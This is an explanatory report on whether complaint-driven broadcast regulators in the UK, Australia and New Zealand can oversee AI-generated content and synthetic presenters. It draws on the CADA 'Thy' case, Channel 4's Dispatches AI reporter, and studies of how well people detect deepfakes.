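# Can complaint-driven media regulation oversee AI-generated content and AI presenters?

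## How complaint-driven media regulation works

In complaint-driven media regulation, most cases begin with a complaint from the public after the content has gone out. The regulator compares the broadcast with a written set of standards and decides whether the broadcaster met them. It does not approve programmes in advance, and it does not monitor most of them. Ofcom, the United Kingdom's communications regulator, works largely in this way, as do the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) and New Zealand's Broadcasting Standards Authority (BSA).

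Lawmakers designed these systems for programmes that a person presented to a whole audience at once. Two uses of AI fit that design less well. A synthetic presenter is a host or newsreader with an AI-generated voice or image, which may be invented or cloned from a real person. Personalised generated media are audio, video or text that AI produces for one user or a small group, such as a morning news bulletin written and voiced separately for each subscriber. A bulletin that a synthetic presenter reads to an entire city is still an ordinary broadcast with an unusual voice, but with personalised media there may be no common broadcast.

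### Licence, code and complaint

A licence allows a company to broadcast under certain conditions. The company, called the licensee, is responsible for everything it airs, including material from a contractor or a piece of software. A content code sets written standards for programmes on matters such as accuracy, harm, fairness and privacy. A complaint alleges that the licensee broke the code in a particular broadcast, which gives the regulator a specific allegation to judge.

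Countries differ in who writes the code. In the United Kingdom, Parliament set the objectives in the Communications Act 2003, Ofcom wrote the Broadcasting Code to meet them, and broadcasters must follow it under the terms of their licences. Australia uses co-regulation, in which industry drafts the code and a public regulator registers and enforces it. The register in ACMA's *Broadcasting industry codes of practice* lists nine such codes, from commercial radio to community television. The two national broadcasters, the ABC and SBS, write their own and don't need ACMA's approval. None of these Australian codes had a rule on AI until 2026, when commercial radio stations accepted a duty to tell listeners about synthetic voices that host regular programmes or news (ACMA, *AI disclosure required under new commercial radio rules*, 2026).

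### The Ofcom procedure

Ofcom handles most complaints about licensed British television and radio under its *Procedures for investigating breaches of content standards for television and radio* (2017). The index in its *Procedures for handling complaints, investigations and sanctions* (2016), last updated in June 2025, still lists the 2017 text as the one in force. Ofcom has a separate procedure for complaints about unfair treatment or invasion of privacy.

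Any person or body may complain to Ofcom within 20 working days of the broadcast. Ofcom prefers people to complain to the broadcaster first but does not require it. Those who do then have 20 working days from the broadcaster's final answer to complain to Ofcom. The complaint should include the programme, channel, date, time and what was wrong, and Ofcom may be unable to investigate if those details are missing. Broadcasters must keep recordings for 42 days for radio, 60 days for most television, and 90 days for ITV1, Channel 4, Channel 5 and the Welsh-language channel S4C. Without a recording, Ofcom could rely only on the complainant's and the broadcaster's memories of the programme.

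Ofcom then assigns the complaint to a case, which holds all the complaints about one programme so that staff can assess them together. Ofcom's reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026) describes one case with 12,315 complaints, all about the 5 July 2026 edition of *Alex Armstrong Tonight* on the news channel GB News. Ofcom opened the case the day after the broadcast and treated the complaints as one matter to decide.

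Ofcom first assesses whether the complaint raises a potentially substantive issue under the code. Staff consider how serious and extensive the matter is, paying particular attention to continuing harm, harm to children and financial harm. They can request the recording, which the broadcaster must provide within five working days, but they do not normally ask the broadcaster to respond to the complaint at this stage. Ofcom aims to finish the assessment within 15 working days. In the GB News case, Ofcom reported its decision to investigate on 10 August, five weeks after opening the file. If Ofcom decides not to investigate, it lists the outcome in its fortnightly bulletin and does not normally write to the complainant again.

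An investigation is slower and more formal, with a target of 50 working days. It runs as follows:

1. Ofcom writes to the broadcaster, names the provisions at issue and allows 10 working days for a reply. It can skip this letter where the breach is a plain matter of fact, such as the number of minutes of advertising.
2. A senior executive settles a Preliminary View, after advice from members of Ofcom's Content Board, a committee with broadcasting experience.
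3. The broadcaster has another 10 working days to respond to that view.
4. A different senior executive, who took no part in the investigation, makes the final decision, again with advice from Content Board members who are new to the matter.
5. Ofcom publishes the decision.

A case may end with a published finding of breach. For more serious breaches, Ofcom can begin a separate sanctions procedure, and the results can include fines and the loss of the licence. It can also issue a direction ordering the broadcaster to take a specific step.

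The BBC's Charter and its Agreement with the government, rather than a licence, bind its UK public services to the Broadcasting Code. Ofcom's *Procedures for investigating breaches of content standards on BBC broadcasting services* (2017) set out a "BBC First" rule, under which viewers must normally complain to the BBC before Ofcom will consider the matter. In the 2017 text, which Ofcom updated in November 2024, viewers have 30 working days from the broadcast to complain. The BBC aims to send a first reply within 10 working days. A dissatisfied viewer can ask for a fuller investigation, which takes 20 working days, or 35 in complex cases, and can then appeal to the BBC's Executive Complaints Unit, which works to the same limits. The BBC's reply times therefore total 50 to 80 working days, after which the viewer has 20 working days to go to Ofcom. Ofcom may step in sooner in exceptional circumstances,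 for instance where a programme is likely to incite crime or may harm children.

### The ACMA procedure

In Australia, a rule like BBC First applies to nearly every broadcaster. A complaint that a programme broke a code must go to the broadcaster before ACMA will consider it, but complaints about breaches of legislation or licence conditions can go straight to ACMA. ACMA's *How to complain to a tv or radio broadcaster* gives time limits of 30 days from the broadcast for commercial television and radio, four weeks for SBS and three months for the ABC.

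The first step can have strict requirements, as it does in commercial radio. Commercial Radio & Audio's *Commercial Radio Code of Practice* (2026), which took effect on 1 July 2026, requires a valid complaint to be made by letter or through the station's online form, with the complainant's name and contact details. A phone call counts only as feedback, unless a disability prevents the listener from writing. The complaint must concern something the complainant heard the station broadcast in Australia, not just read about. Privacy complaints are exempt from this requirement, but only the person whose privacy is at stake, or a representative, can make one. The process does not cover material on the station's website or social media.

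The station must then use its best endeavours to give a substantive written answer within 30 business days. If it needs to investigate or take advice, it must acknowledge the complaint within those 30 days and give a final reply within 45. Stations do not always meet these deadlines. ACMA reported in *Enforcement action against Kyle & Jackie O Show licensees for complaint-handling breaches* (2026) that the programme's Sydney licensee had missed the 30-day limit on six of the seven code complaints it received between August and October 2024.

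A complainant who finds the station's answer inadequate, or who has had no response after 60 days, can take the matter to ACMA. A station that uses its full allowance of 45 business days, which is at least 63 calendar days, can still be preparing its final reply when the 60 days run out.

ACMA staff then assess the complaint, considering any reply, a copy of the broadcast, the relevant rules and the public interest, according to ACMA's *Action on content complaints and investigations* (2026). Until October 2014, the law required ACMA to investigate every valid complaint that was not frivolous, vexatious or made in bad faith. An amendment replaced "must" with "may", and ACMA now investigates if it thinks that desirable. *More discretion for ACMA, less red tape for stations*, in the trade publication radioinfo, reported that the change was meant to let ACMA drop misconceived, trivial or stale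 complaints and use its resources better. In an investigation, ACMA can summon people and documents and take evidence on oath. If a broadcaster has breached a code, ACMA can agree remedial measures with it, accept a court-enforceable undertaking, or add a condition to its licence.

### New Zealand's Broadcasting Standards Authority

The BSA works more like a small tribunal than an inspectorate. New Zealand's Broadcasting Act 1989 makes every broadcaster directly responsible for maintaining standards, and codes that the BSA issues or approves set out the details. A viewer or listener has 20 working days from the broadcast to complain formally to the broadcaster, which ordinarily has 20 working days to answer but can extend that time. A complainant who is still dissatisfied then has 20 working days to refer the matter to the BSA, though a privacy complaint can go there directly. The BSA reads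 the submissions, reviews the broadcast, and upholds or rejects the complaint in a published decision. If it upholds the complaint, it can order the broadcaster to air a statement or pay costs.

### Powers to act without a complaint

Regulators differ in how much they depend on complaints. New Zealand is at one end of the range because the 1989 Act gives the BSA no general power to open a case about a programme nobody has complained about. Ofcom can launch an investigation on its own initiative, against the BBC as well as licensees, and follows the same steps as after a complaint. ACMA can also assess and investigate a broadcast "in the absence of a complaint".

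A defective complaint can still lead to an investigation if ACMA chooses, because its general power to investigate does not depend on a valid complaint. The Federal Court of Australia upheld this power in *Harbour Radio Pty Limited v Australian Communications and Media Authority* (2015). In September 2013 Alan Jones, a breakfast host on the Sydney station 2GB, gave listeners wrong figures about global warming, and two people complained. The station denied receiving one complaint and rejected the other as too vague, noting that its author had learned of the broadcast from *Media Watch*, a television programme about the press. ACMA decided to rely on its general power, and the licensee sued. The court dismissed the case, and radioinfo reported that the judge confirmed ACMA has "an independent discretion to commence investigations".

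In practice, public concern often helps prompt such investigations. When ACMA (2025) opened two inquiries into possible systemic failings at *The Kyle & Jackie O Show*, a commercial radio breakfast programme, it cited community concerns about a range of content as well as its own concerns about the licensees. The inquiries went beyond any single complaint, but ACMA was still responding to people who had heard the show. In proactive monitoring, a regulator goes further and searches for breaches itself. Both Ofcom and ACMA have the legal power to do this, and the question for AI-generated media is mostly whether they have the capacity.

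### Police patrols and fire alarms

The standard account of why anyone would supervise by complaint comes from American political science. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) answered critics who thought the United States Congress neglected its duty to supervise government agencies. It distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative, to find violations and discourage others. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agencies' decisions, report violations and seek a remedy. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had not neglected oversight but had sensibly preferred the fire alarm kind. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) still uses these terms in a section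 heading.

They favoured alarms partly because of cost. A patrol spends much of its time on conduct that turns out to be lawful or that troubles nobody, whereas under an alarm system the people who complain bear much of the expense of finding violations. They also thought alarms were better at finding violations. A patrol examines only a sample and will miss violations outside it. Legislative goals are also often so vague that an official reading files cannot easily tell whether an agency has violated them until somebody brings a specific complaint.

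Both arguments apply to broadcasting. A station that is on air around the clock broadcasts 8,760 hours a year, roughly the working time of five full-time listeners, and a regulator may have hundreds of stations to supervise, whereas the audience is already listening. Content codes are also vague in the way McCubbins and Schwartz described: the Australian radio code forbids content that offends "generally accepted standards of decency", and complaints give some evidence of what those standards are. Another of their reasons does not apply, because members of Congress could win credit with supporters by responding to their complaints, while a regulator has no voters to please. The cost argument is also weaker than it was in 1984, since software can now transcribe and search broadcasts in bulk.

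Later theorists asked how reliable the people who raise the alarm are. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) reviews two problems. The first is bias, which the economist Canice Prendergast analysed in 2003. Students protest when a teaching assistant marks them too low but not when the mark is too high, so the professor hears only about the low marks. Audiences plausibly do the same, reporting what offends them but not a false story that suits them. The second problem is crying wolf. If people with strong views raise the alarm too often, the authority learns to ignore them. Ofcom gets some protection from this by grouping thousands of complaints into one case, so it doesn't have to make more decisions when more people complain.

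Cameron and Gordon add that, in elections, a challenger's alarm informs voters only if they can verify it with almost no effort, since otherwise the incumbent can dismiss it as fake. In broadcasting, the compulsory recording meets this requirement because anyone at the regulator can play back the programme that the complainant heard. The dispute is then only about what the code allows.

### Five conditions for the method to work

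Read as a chain, the procedures in all three countries presuppose five things. They come in the order in which a complaint meets them.

A complaint requires someone to encounter the content, see that something is wrong with it, and be able to say what it was and when it aired. That is easy with an obscenity at breakfast time and harder with a plausible error in a news item. When the presenter is synthetic, a listener can still complain about a false statement without suspecting that a machine voiced it. But a complaint that the station concealed its use of AI depends on somebody detecting the AI or learning about it from another source.

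Regulators judge broadcasts against the code, not the complainant's sense of what is proper. Someone who simply dislikes hearing an artificial newsreader has no grounds for complaint unless a provision covers the use of artificial newsreaders, or the newsreader's words break a rule that would also bind a human presenter.

**An identifiable body is responsible, and the regulator can reach it.** Broadcast licensing ensures this by making a company responsible for each frequency or channel, but only for what it broadcasts under the licence. When the same voice appears on the station's website, it is already outside the Australian radio complaints process. Even for licensed broadcasts, a station does not breach the 2026 radio code if the failure came from something beyond its control, whether another person's act or a technical fault. The wording leaves open whether a supplier's faulty AI output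 would count.

**The regulator can sort the complaints.** Staff must be able to separate serious complaints from the many that are trivial, mistaken or repeated. Ofcom does this largely by grouping complaints by programme, which works because thousands of people are describing the same recording. ACMA relies more on broadcasters resolving complaints first and on its own freedom to decline the rest.

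A finding works mainly by changing what the licensee and others watching the case do next, because the audience has already heard the programme. Whether it changes their conduct depends on how quickly the decision arrives, what penalty the broadcaster can expect, and whether the broadcaster has a licence or reputation it would mind losing.

A regulator that acts on its own initiative doesn't need a complaint from the public, so it avoids much of the sorting that complaints involve. It still has to find the content and needs a rule, a responsible body and a finding that someone will follow.

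## AI presenters on air, and whether audiences notice them

In 2025 two broadcasters put synthetic presenters on air without telling the audience at the start. The Sydney radio station CADA did not disclose this for about six months, until a journalist investigated. In Britain, Channel 4 used an AI-generated reporter throughout a documentary and told viewers just before it ended.

### Thy, CADA's weekday host

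ARN Media, the group behind *The Kyle & Jackie O Show*, owns CADA, a youth music station that broadcasts on digital radio in Sydney and streams through the iHeartRadio app. CADA's weekday programme from 11am to 3pm had a host called Thy, whose voice was synthetic. Nothing on CADA's websites told listeners this. Thy's web page had a single photograph of a young Asian woman and gave no surname.

ElevenLabs, whose software ARN used, later explained that Thy's voice was cloned from that of an ARN employee who worked in finance and had consented to its use. ARN uploaded samples of her speech, and the synthetic version was live within an hour. The station could then use text-to-speech software to produce new announcements in her voice without recording her again.

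Accounts differ on who wrote the announcements. Radioinfo reported that AI generated the content of each voice break as well as the sound. According to The Carpet's *Radio's Most Cynical AI Experiment Just Got Exposed*, a person had to write every sentence, feed it into ElevenLabs, and load the resulting audio into the station's playback system. Lee (2025), in *'Tokenistic and backwards'* for the trade publication Mediaweek, reported that ARN declined to name the staff who wrote Thy's scripts, which suggests that people had at least some part in writing them. The station, as licensee, would be responsible for the words either way, but a person who types each line has a chance to catch a mistake before it airs.

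Stephanie Coombes, who publishes the newsletter The Carpet, exposed the arrangement after receiving a tip that Thy did not exist. She described her checks in *Meet Thy*. CADA's other hosts had biographies several paragraphs long and photographs from various shoots. Thy had no biography and no social media accounts, which is odd for a young broadcaster, and Coombes found no announcement of Thy's hiring in the trade press. People inside the company told Coombes they had never heard of Thy, who was not listed on the staff intranet. An image search found Thy's photograph only on two company websites.

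Coombes then listened to the programme on a Friday, and the host did not speak at all. In an archive of past broadcasts, she found that Thy had not been on air for a fortnight. Before that, the nearest thing to a host was a "rather mechanical-sounding" female voice that announced the coming songs shortly before the top of the hour. On two consecutive days the voice said "old school", once about Beyoncé and once about David Guetta. Coombes isolated the two clips and thought they were identical.

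That comparison suggested that Thy's voice was AI-generated but didn't prove it, because a station can also reuse a recording of a human voice. Coombes herself allowed a slim chance that Thy was a shy colleague. Firmer evidence came after she published, when one source told her that the photograph showed a real employee who did not work on air, and another confirmed that the station used AI to make the voice tracks. Sam Buckingham-Jones of the *Australian Financial Review* then got the story confirmed. Coombes said a couple of other outlets had also looked into Thy, but ARN had obfuscated.

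ARN told Mediaweek that it was "trialling AI audio tools" with the voice of a team member. It said that Thy was the employee's real name and that the photograph was also hers, although Coombes's source had said she went by another name. Lee (2025) reported in *ARN’s AI voice creator speaks out on 'presenter' Thy* that by 28 April ARN had still not answered the question of whether it had paid the employee for taking part.

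### Whether any listener had complained

Neither The Carpet nor Mediaweek mentions a listener complaining to CADA or ACMA during the six months. Lee's first article names Coombes as the first to voice concerns, and she began with a tip rather than something she had heard on the radio. Some press accounts do credit listeners with the discovery. The Independent's *Australian radio station secretly used an AI host for six months* says listeners began to question the host's identity after that time, and Lee's second article refers to listeners who noticed Thy's accent and appearance.

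Somebody may still have complained to the station without the public knowing. In its published views on the industry's 2025 code review, ACMA (2025) noted that the public has little information about how broadcasters assess complaints or what comes of them. ARN was also unreliable in answering complaints during this period, replying late to those about *The Kyle & Jackie O Show*.

In any case, no AI rule would have supported a complaint about the concealment. Dudley-Nicholson, in *Artificial announcers to be outed in radio rule refresh*, a report for the news agency AAP, points out that CADA did not reveal the AI voice because nothing required it to. The disclosure rule for commercial radio came more than a year after the AI voice was exposed.

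The code review shows how a regulator can miss a problem that listeners don't report. ACMA described complaints as "the principal means" by which it monitors compliance, and it drew on complaints and recent investigations when it listed its concerns in April 2025. These included indecency at breakfast time, which had led to several investigations, and news standards, with ACMA noting that the share of complaints about news and current affairs had grown from 7% in 2020–21 to 11% in 2023–24. ACMA discussed generative AI as a source of misinformation that stations might repeat, but it did not mention synthetic presenters, although one had been on air in Sydney for months.

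Once objections to Thy began, they came quickly and mostly from people who work in broadcasting. Coombes had counted the hosts on nine ARN stations and found that only Thy outwardly appeared to come from a minority background. Teresa Lim, vice president of the Australian Association of Voice Actors, told Mediaweek that listeners "have been deceived into thinking it's a real person". She asked for a public apology and for labels on all AI-generated programming. She also doubted that a finance department employee could give informed consent to a clone that others could make say anything.

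Audience figures give no sign that listeners left. WorldDAB's *CADA tops DAB+ listening in Sydney* (2025) records a gain of 14,000 listeners, largely aged 18 to 24, but in a ratings survey that ended before the exposure. Seven months after the exposure, Thy was still on air, and WorldDAB's *New heights for CADA in Sydney* (2025) put the station's audience in the city at 151,000. These figures do not show whether the audience cared, because they count people who tuned in to the station at any time, including other shows, and nobody asked them whether they knew about Thy. Many of those listening in November may never have seen the coverage in April, and others may have come for the music and given no thought to the presenter.

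The format also gave listeners very little to notice. Someone listening at work would have heard a short announcement about once an hour, and on some days none. A synthetic newsreader that speaks for several minutes at a time gives an attentive listener far more opportunity to notice that the voice is artificial.

### The Dispatches presenter

On 20 October 2025 Channel 4 broadcast *Will AI Take My Job?*, an episode of its current affairs series *Dispatches*. The film set human workers against machines in medicine, law, fashion and music. A reporter appeared throughout, apparently in different locations. At the end she told viewers that she did not exist and had never been on location, and that AI had generated her image and voice. The Independent's *Channel 4’s Dispatches claims to be the first to use AI presenter* gives her name as Aisha Gaban.

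According to Channel 4's announcement, the AI fashion brand Seraphinne Vallora made the presenter for the production company Kalel, using written prompts to create a realistic figure who could perform to camera. Her appearance involved no real-world filming. Channel 4 presented the film as a deliberate stunt and argued that the closing disclosure met its own guidelines, which commit it to telling audiences when it uses AI. Louisa Compton, its head of news and current affairs, said that the channel would not make a habit of using AI presenters and that the film showed how easily a programme can "hoodwink audiences" when they cannot check what they see.

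The broadcast is weaker evidence for that claim than it could have been, because Channel 4's account includes no test of how many viewers were fooled. Channel 4 called the presenter almost indistinguishable from a real person, but it had an interest in the stunt's success, and the script included a line saying that some viewers might have guessed. A survey a minute before the reveal would have shown how many viewers had noticed under ordinary conditions, which is rarely measured.

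The film would be more useful as a test of what audiences do once they know. Everyone who stayed to the end learned that the presenter was synthetic, so any complaints from them would reflect how many objected and how many of those wrote in, rather than how many noticed the AI. Some of the reaction took place outside the complaints process. TechRadar's *Channel 4 makes history with Britain's first AI TV presenter* reported that viewers were comparing the twist to *Black Mirror*, the television drama about technology.

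It is unclear how many people complained to Ofcom. Ofcom's *Weekly audience report* (2025) leaves out programmes with fewer than 50 complaints, so a small number would not appear there. If Ofcom assessed complaints but did not pursue them, they would appear in its fortnightly Bulletin under "assessed, not pursued". Even if nobody complained, it would be hard to draw conclusions about Thy, because Channel 4 revealed within the hour that its presenter was AI-generated. The film was also about AI, so viewers could reasonably take the deception as part of its argument. CADA's listeners got no such explanation.

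### Other deployments, open and concealed

Synthetic presenters are no longer a novelty. In a paper on AI in the media, ACMA (2026) lists AI-generated radio presenters among the growing uses of generative AI. The Australian networks SCA, ARN and Nova also use AI for personalised listening, advertising and operations, though they do not necessarily all have synthetic hosts. In its statement on Thy, ElevenLabs named three companies that were building full automation tools for radio stations. ElevenLabs had a commercial interest in promoting this market, but the tools exist and stations can buy them.

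Broadcasters have openly identified most of the best-known AI presenters as AI. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua introduced an AI newsreader in 2018, modelled on one of its human anchors. The South Korean channel MBN followed in 2020 with a digital copy of its anchor Kim Ju-ha, and the Indian news channel Aaj Tak launched an invented newsreader called Sana in 2023. All three advertised the technology because its novelty was the attraction, so viewers who disliked these newsreaders didn't have to work out for themselves that they were AI.

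Audiences can react quickly when a station is open about using AI presenters. In October 2024 Off Radio Kraków, a channel of Polish public radio, relaunched with three AI presenters in place of human ones. It told listeners what it was doing, so they could object from the first day. It also broadcast a simulated interview with the poet Wisława Szymborska, who had died in 2012. Mateusz Demski, a journalist who had worked there, published a protest letter that drew thousands of signatures, and the station ended the experiment after about a week. Thy, by contrast, was on air for six months in secret and stayed on air after being exposed. Disclosure was not the only difference between the two cases. Many of the Polish protesters were angry about the loss of journalists' jobs, and a simulated interview with a dead Nobel laureate is more provocative than a song announcement.

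The only concealed AI presenters on record are those that somebody exposed, so the number of known cases is a minimum, and nobody can say how far below the true number it is. CADA's was discovered through a tip, a persistent journalist and the host's suspiciously few traces of a life outside the studio. Giving the host a surname and a few social media posts would have removed several of Coombes's clues. ISPR's *Channel 4 makes TV history with Britain’s first AI presenter* (2025) adds that AI news anchors were already appearing on social media, where there may be no licensed broadcaster to expose.

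Cost will affect how common the practice becomes. Coombes estimated that a casual presenter for Thy's shift would have cost about A$35,000 a year, and she suspected that ARN's contract with ElevenLabs cost about as much, which would mean ARN saved little. Nick Parnes, Kalel's chief executive, said in Channel 4's announcement that using an AI presenter instead of a human was becoming more economical every week. A station would also spread the cost of a software contract further by using it for many shifts instead of a single four-hour programme.

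### How well people detect synthetic voices and faces

Experiments suggest that most people are poor at detecting synthetic faces even when they are trying. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid (2022) asked 315 participants to each sort 128 faces, drawn from a set of 800, into real and synthetic. Their average accuracy was 48%, about the same as chance. A second group of 219 people, who received some training and were told after each answer whether they were right, reached only 59%. The experiment used still pictures, and a moving presenter may show other signs of being synthetic, but image generators have also improved a great deal since 2022.

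People have done somewhat better with voices. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, Kimberly Mai and colleagues (2023) played real and synthetic clips in English or Mandarin to 529 people, who caught the synthetic speech 73% of the time. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025) tested cloned voices like Thy's in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. Participants identified an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time, and when they heard a clone beside the real speaker, they took the two for the same person in about 80% of cases.

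All of these participants knew that some of what they saw or heard was fake, and judging it was their only task. A radio listener is driving or working and has no reason to suspect the host. The share who notice unprompted should therefore be well below 60%, although nobody appears to have measured it for a real broadcast. However, unlike people in a laboratory, regular listeners hear the same voice for months and may come to recognise its repeated intonation. Even 1% of an audience of 150,000 would be 1,500 people, so some of CADA's listeners quite likely had doubts about Thy.

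A listener's suspicion that a presenter is synthetic may be weak grounds for a complaint. Suppose, for illustration, that a listener judges any voice correctly 70% of the time and that five presenters in every 100 are synthetic. On average, the listener will suspect 3.5 of the synthetic presenters and 28.5 of the 95 human ones, so only about one suspicion in nine is correct. If listeners acted on every suspicion, stations would spend much of their time confirming that their presenters were human, and staff might well learn to dismiss such complaints. Cameron and Gordon described this crying-wolf problem, though here it would come from honest mistakes instead of strong opinions. Listeners who know that they often misjudge voices may not complain at all.

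### What Ofcom's AI complaint counts include

Between 16 November 2023 and 27 May 2026, Ofcom received 234 complaints that matched a request for AI-related terms, or fewer than two a week. This is the wider of two counts released in reply to freedom of information requests, and it covers online services as well as television and radio. The 2025 series of *Love Island* alone drew 14,121 complaints, according to Ofcom's *TV’s most complained about shows of 2025*.

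Some of the 234 complaints are not about AI-generated content, and the count probably misses some that are. The request listed 18 search terms, including "AI", "deepfake", "chatbot" and the names of several products. Two of those names, Claude and Gemini, are also a first name and a star sign. A complaint could also match because the writer had used a chatbot to check a fact, or because a programme had discussed AI. The list did not include "robot", "fake voice" or "cloned", which a puzzled listener might well use. Ofcom declined to say how the complaints divided between platforms, citing a legal bar on disclosing information about particular businesses, so the number about broadcasting is unknown.

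The narrower count covers the word "ChatGPT". In November 2025 Ofcom reported five broadcasting complaints that mentioned it since November 2022, and eight about online safety that mentioned it or its maker, OpenAI. The five broadcasting complaints were these:

| Programme | Service | Date | Issue recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vanessa Feltz* | TalkTV | 2 November 2023 | Generally accepted standards |
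| *Mark Steel's in Town* | BBC Radio 4 Extra | 15 July 2024 | Religious discrimination or offence |
| *Jeremy Vine* | 5 | 27 May 2025 | Materially misleading |
| *This Morning* | ITV1 | 21 July 2025 | Materially misleading |
| *Britain's Newsroom* | GB News | 23 September 2025 | Materially misleading |

Ofcom withheld the text of the complaints, so ChatGPT's role in each is unknown. The programmes have well-known human presenters, and none of the recorded issues suggests a synthetic one. A complaint about the *Dispatches* reporter would also have had no reason to mention ChatGPT.

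Low counts like these have several possible explanations. Synthetic presenters and AI-generated items may be rare on British television and radio. They may be common but rarely bother anyone. Or they may be common and objectionable, but audiences have not noticed them. Ofcom would receive few complaints in all three cases, so the totals don't distinguish between them.

### Expected complaints

A simple formula makes the problem easier to see. The number of complaints that a regulator or station can expect is

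expected complaints = people reached × share who notice × share of those who object × share of those who complain.

Each share applies only to the people who remain after the previous step. The shares are multiplied together, so if any one is very small, there will be few complaints, however large the others are.

The steps resemble a well-known account of how disputes begin. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980–81), the American scholars William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat divided the process into naming, blaming and claiming. People name an injury when they recognise that an experience has harmed them, blame when they hold someone else responsible, and claim when they ask that person or organisation for a remedy. For example, shipyard workers who installed insulation had taken it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after some years. Claims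 for compensation became possible once they saw the condition, asbestosis, as a disease.

Felstiner, Abel and Sarat argued that most potential disputes disappear at the early stages, where researchers have the most trouble seeing them, because court files don't record injuries that victims never recognised. Undisclosed AI presenters fit this account closely, since a listener who believes the host is human doesn't know there is anything to object to. Listeners who do notice should find it fairly easy to blame the station, which is responsible for what it airs. Complaining takes more effort, especially under the formalities of the Australian radio code, and many annoyed listeners will tell a friend or post a remark instead. ACMA recognised this in its views on the code review, where it mentioned social media as another outlet for listeners' concerns and suggested that the industry regularly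 research listeners' views.

The following worked example is illustrative, and its figures are invented. In each row the regulator can expect three complaints.

| Situation | People reached | Notice | Object, of those who notice | Complain, of those who object | Expected complaints | Would object if they knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little noticing | 1,000,000 | 3% | 10% | 0.1% | 3 | 100,000 |
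| Little use | 30,000 | 100% | 10% | 0.1% | 3 | 3,000 |
| Little objection | 1,000,000 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 3 | 3,000 |

In the top row, a million people hear the presenter and 30,000 of them notice the AI. A tenth of those, 3,000 people, object, and one objector in 1,000 complains, which makes three complaints. If people who haven't noticed would object at the same rate, as the last column assumes, 100,000 people in the top row would object if they knew, over 30 times as many as in either of the other rows. A regulator that saw only the three complaints could not tell which row applied.

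The invented rates for objecting and complaining are in line with figures for some real programmes. In September 2023 *Dispatches* broadcast allegations of sexual assault against the comedian Russell Brand, which he denied. Chortle's *Russell Brand* (2023) reports that 1.8 million people watched and 183 complained to Ofcom that the programme was materially misleading, or about one complaint for every 9,800 viewers. In 2025 a Channel 4 documentary about Bonnie Blue, who makes pornography, drew more than a million viewers and 160 complaints, according to Broadcast's *All Ofcom articles*, or at most one complaint for every 6,250 viewers. Viewers could easily notice what they might object to in these programmes, because both dealt with their subjects openly and caused a public row.

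At an assumed rate of one complaint for every 10,000 people who notice, the regulator could have expected 15 complaints if all 150,000 CADA listeners had known about Thy, but only 0.45 if 3% had. If listeners decide independently whether to complain, the chance of no complaints in the 3% case is e<sup>−0.45</sup>, or about 64%. Receiving none would then be the most likely result, even if thousands of listeners would have objected had they known. If everyone had known, the chance of no complaints would have been less than one in a million, so receiving none would have been good evidence that listeners minded much less than the assumed rate implies.

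These figures probably make the complaints system look more effective than it is. A synthetic voice that introduces songs is likely to upset fewer people than a film about sexual assault, and complaining formally to an Australian radio station takes more effort than complaining to Ofcom. But the calculation is also too pessimistic in one respect, because people do not notice independently of one another. An entire audience can learn about a synthetic presenter from one newspaper article in a day, and many complaints may follow, some from people who had never heard the programme. The expected number of complaints therefore depends heavily on whether someone like Coombes gets a tip.

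One well-founded complaint can be enough for a regulator to act. In October 2025 Ofcom (2025) found that the BBC documentary *Gaza: How to Survive a Warzone* had broken the rule against materially misleading the audience, after 20 complaints that had completed the BBC's own process. The programme had not disclosed that its narrator's father held a position in the Hamas-run administration. As with Thy, the missing fact concerned the speaker, and viewers could not have learned it from the programme itself. For a concealed AI presenter, the chance of at least one complaint may therefore be the most useful figure. In the CADA example, that chance is about 36% if 3% of listeners notice, though the complaint could have succeeded only if the broadcast had broken a rule.

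## What content codes require of synthetic media

A content code can cover synthetic presenters with general rules alone or with an added rule about AI. Ofcom applies its existing rules whatever technology is used to make a programme. Australia's commercial radio stations kept their general rules and added one about AI voices in 2026.

### Ofcom's existing rules

Ofcom's *Synthetic media (including deepfakes) in broadcast programming*, a two-page note to broadcasters dated 3 April 2023, sets out the British approach. It defines synthetic media as video, images, text or voice that AI has generated in whole or in part, so the term covers both a written script and an AI-generated newsreader. Ofcom worried that broadcasters might air fake footage from the internet, that audiences might stop trusting what they see, and that deepfakes might be unfair to real people or invade their privacy. But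 it was "confident that the existing rules" would protect audiences. It advised licensees to consider whether their compliance processes needed to change, but did not ask them to label AI-generated material.

Of the rules that Ofcom named, Rule 2.2 comes closest to a ban on concealed AI. Under it, factual programmes must not materially mislead the audience. The word "materially" means that a false impression is not enough by itself, and Ofcom uses the rule against misleading content that could cause harm or offence. AI-generated footage of a riot that never happened, shown as real in a documentary, would plainly break the rule. A synthetic voice that introduces songs probably would not, because a music show is hardly a factual programme and a listener who takes the voice for a person comes to little harm.

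A synthetic reporter is a harder case. Ofcom's decision on the BBC's Gaza documentary concerned a missing fact about the narrator that could affect how much viewers trusted his account. Viewers also trust a reporter partly because the reporter was at the scene. If Channel 4 had never admitted that its *Dispatches* presenter had not been on location, a viewer could have argued with some force that the film relied on a witness who did not exist.

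Rule 5.1 requires broadcasters to report news with due accuracy. Antoniou (2023), in *Ofcom guidance to broadcasters on synthetic media*, explains that "due" means adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. The rule covers factual errors whether a journalist or a language model made them. In October 2025, according to ACMA's *Artificial intelligence in media* (2026), a journalist at a regional Australian newspaper reported that an internal AI system had put a false headline on a story. The journalist caught the error before it went to print. If a British station broadcast a similar mistake, Ofcom could act whether or not it knew AI was involved. The rule does not prevent a broadcaster from using a synthetic voice to read accurate news.

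The offence rules, 2.1 and 2.3, concern generally accepted standards and allow potentially offensive material if the context justifies it. They apply to what a synthetic presenter says, as they would to a human presenter. They could also apply to the choice of person to imitate. An interview with a simulated dead poet, like the one on Off Radio Kraków, might distress the poet's family or admirers even if the station announced that it was a simulation.

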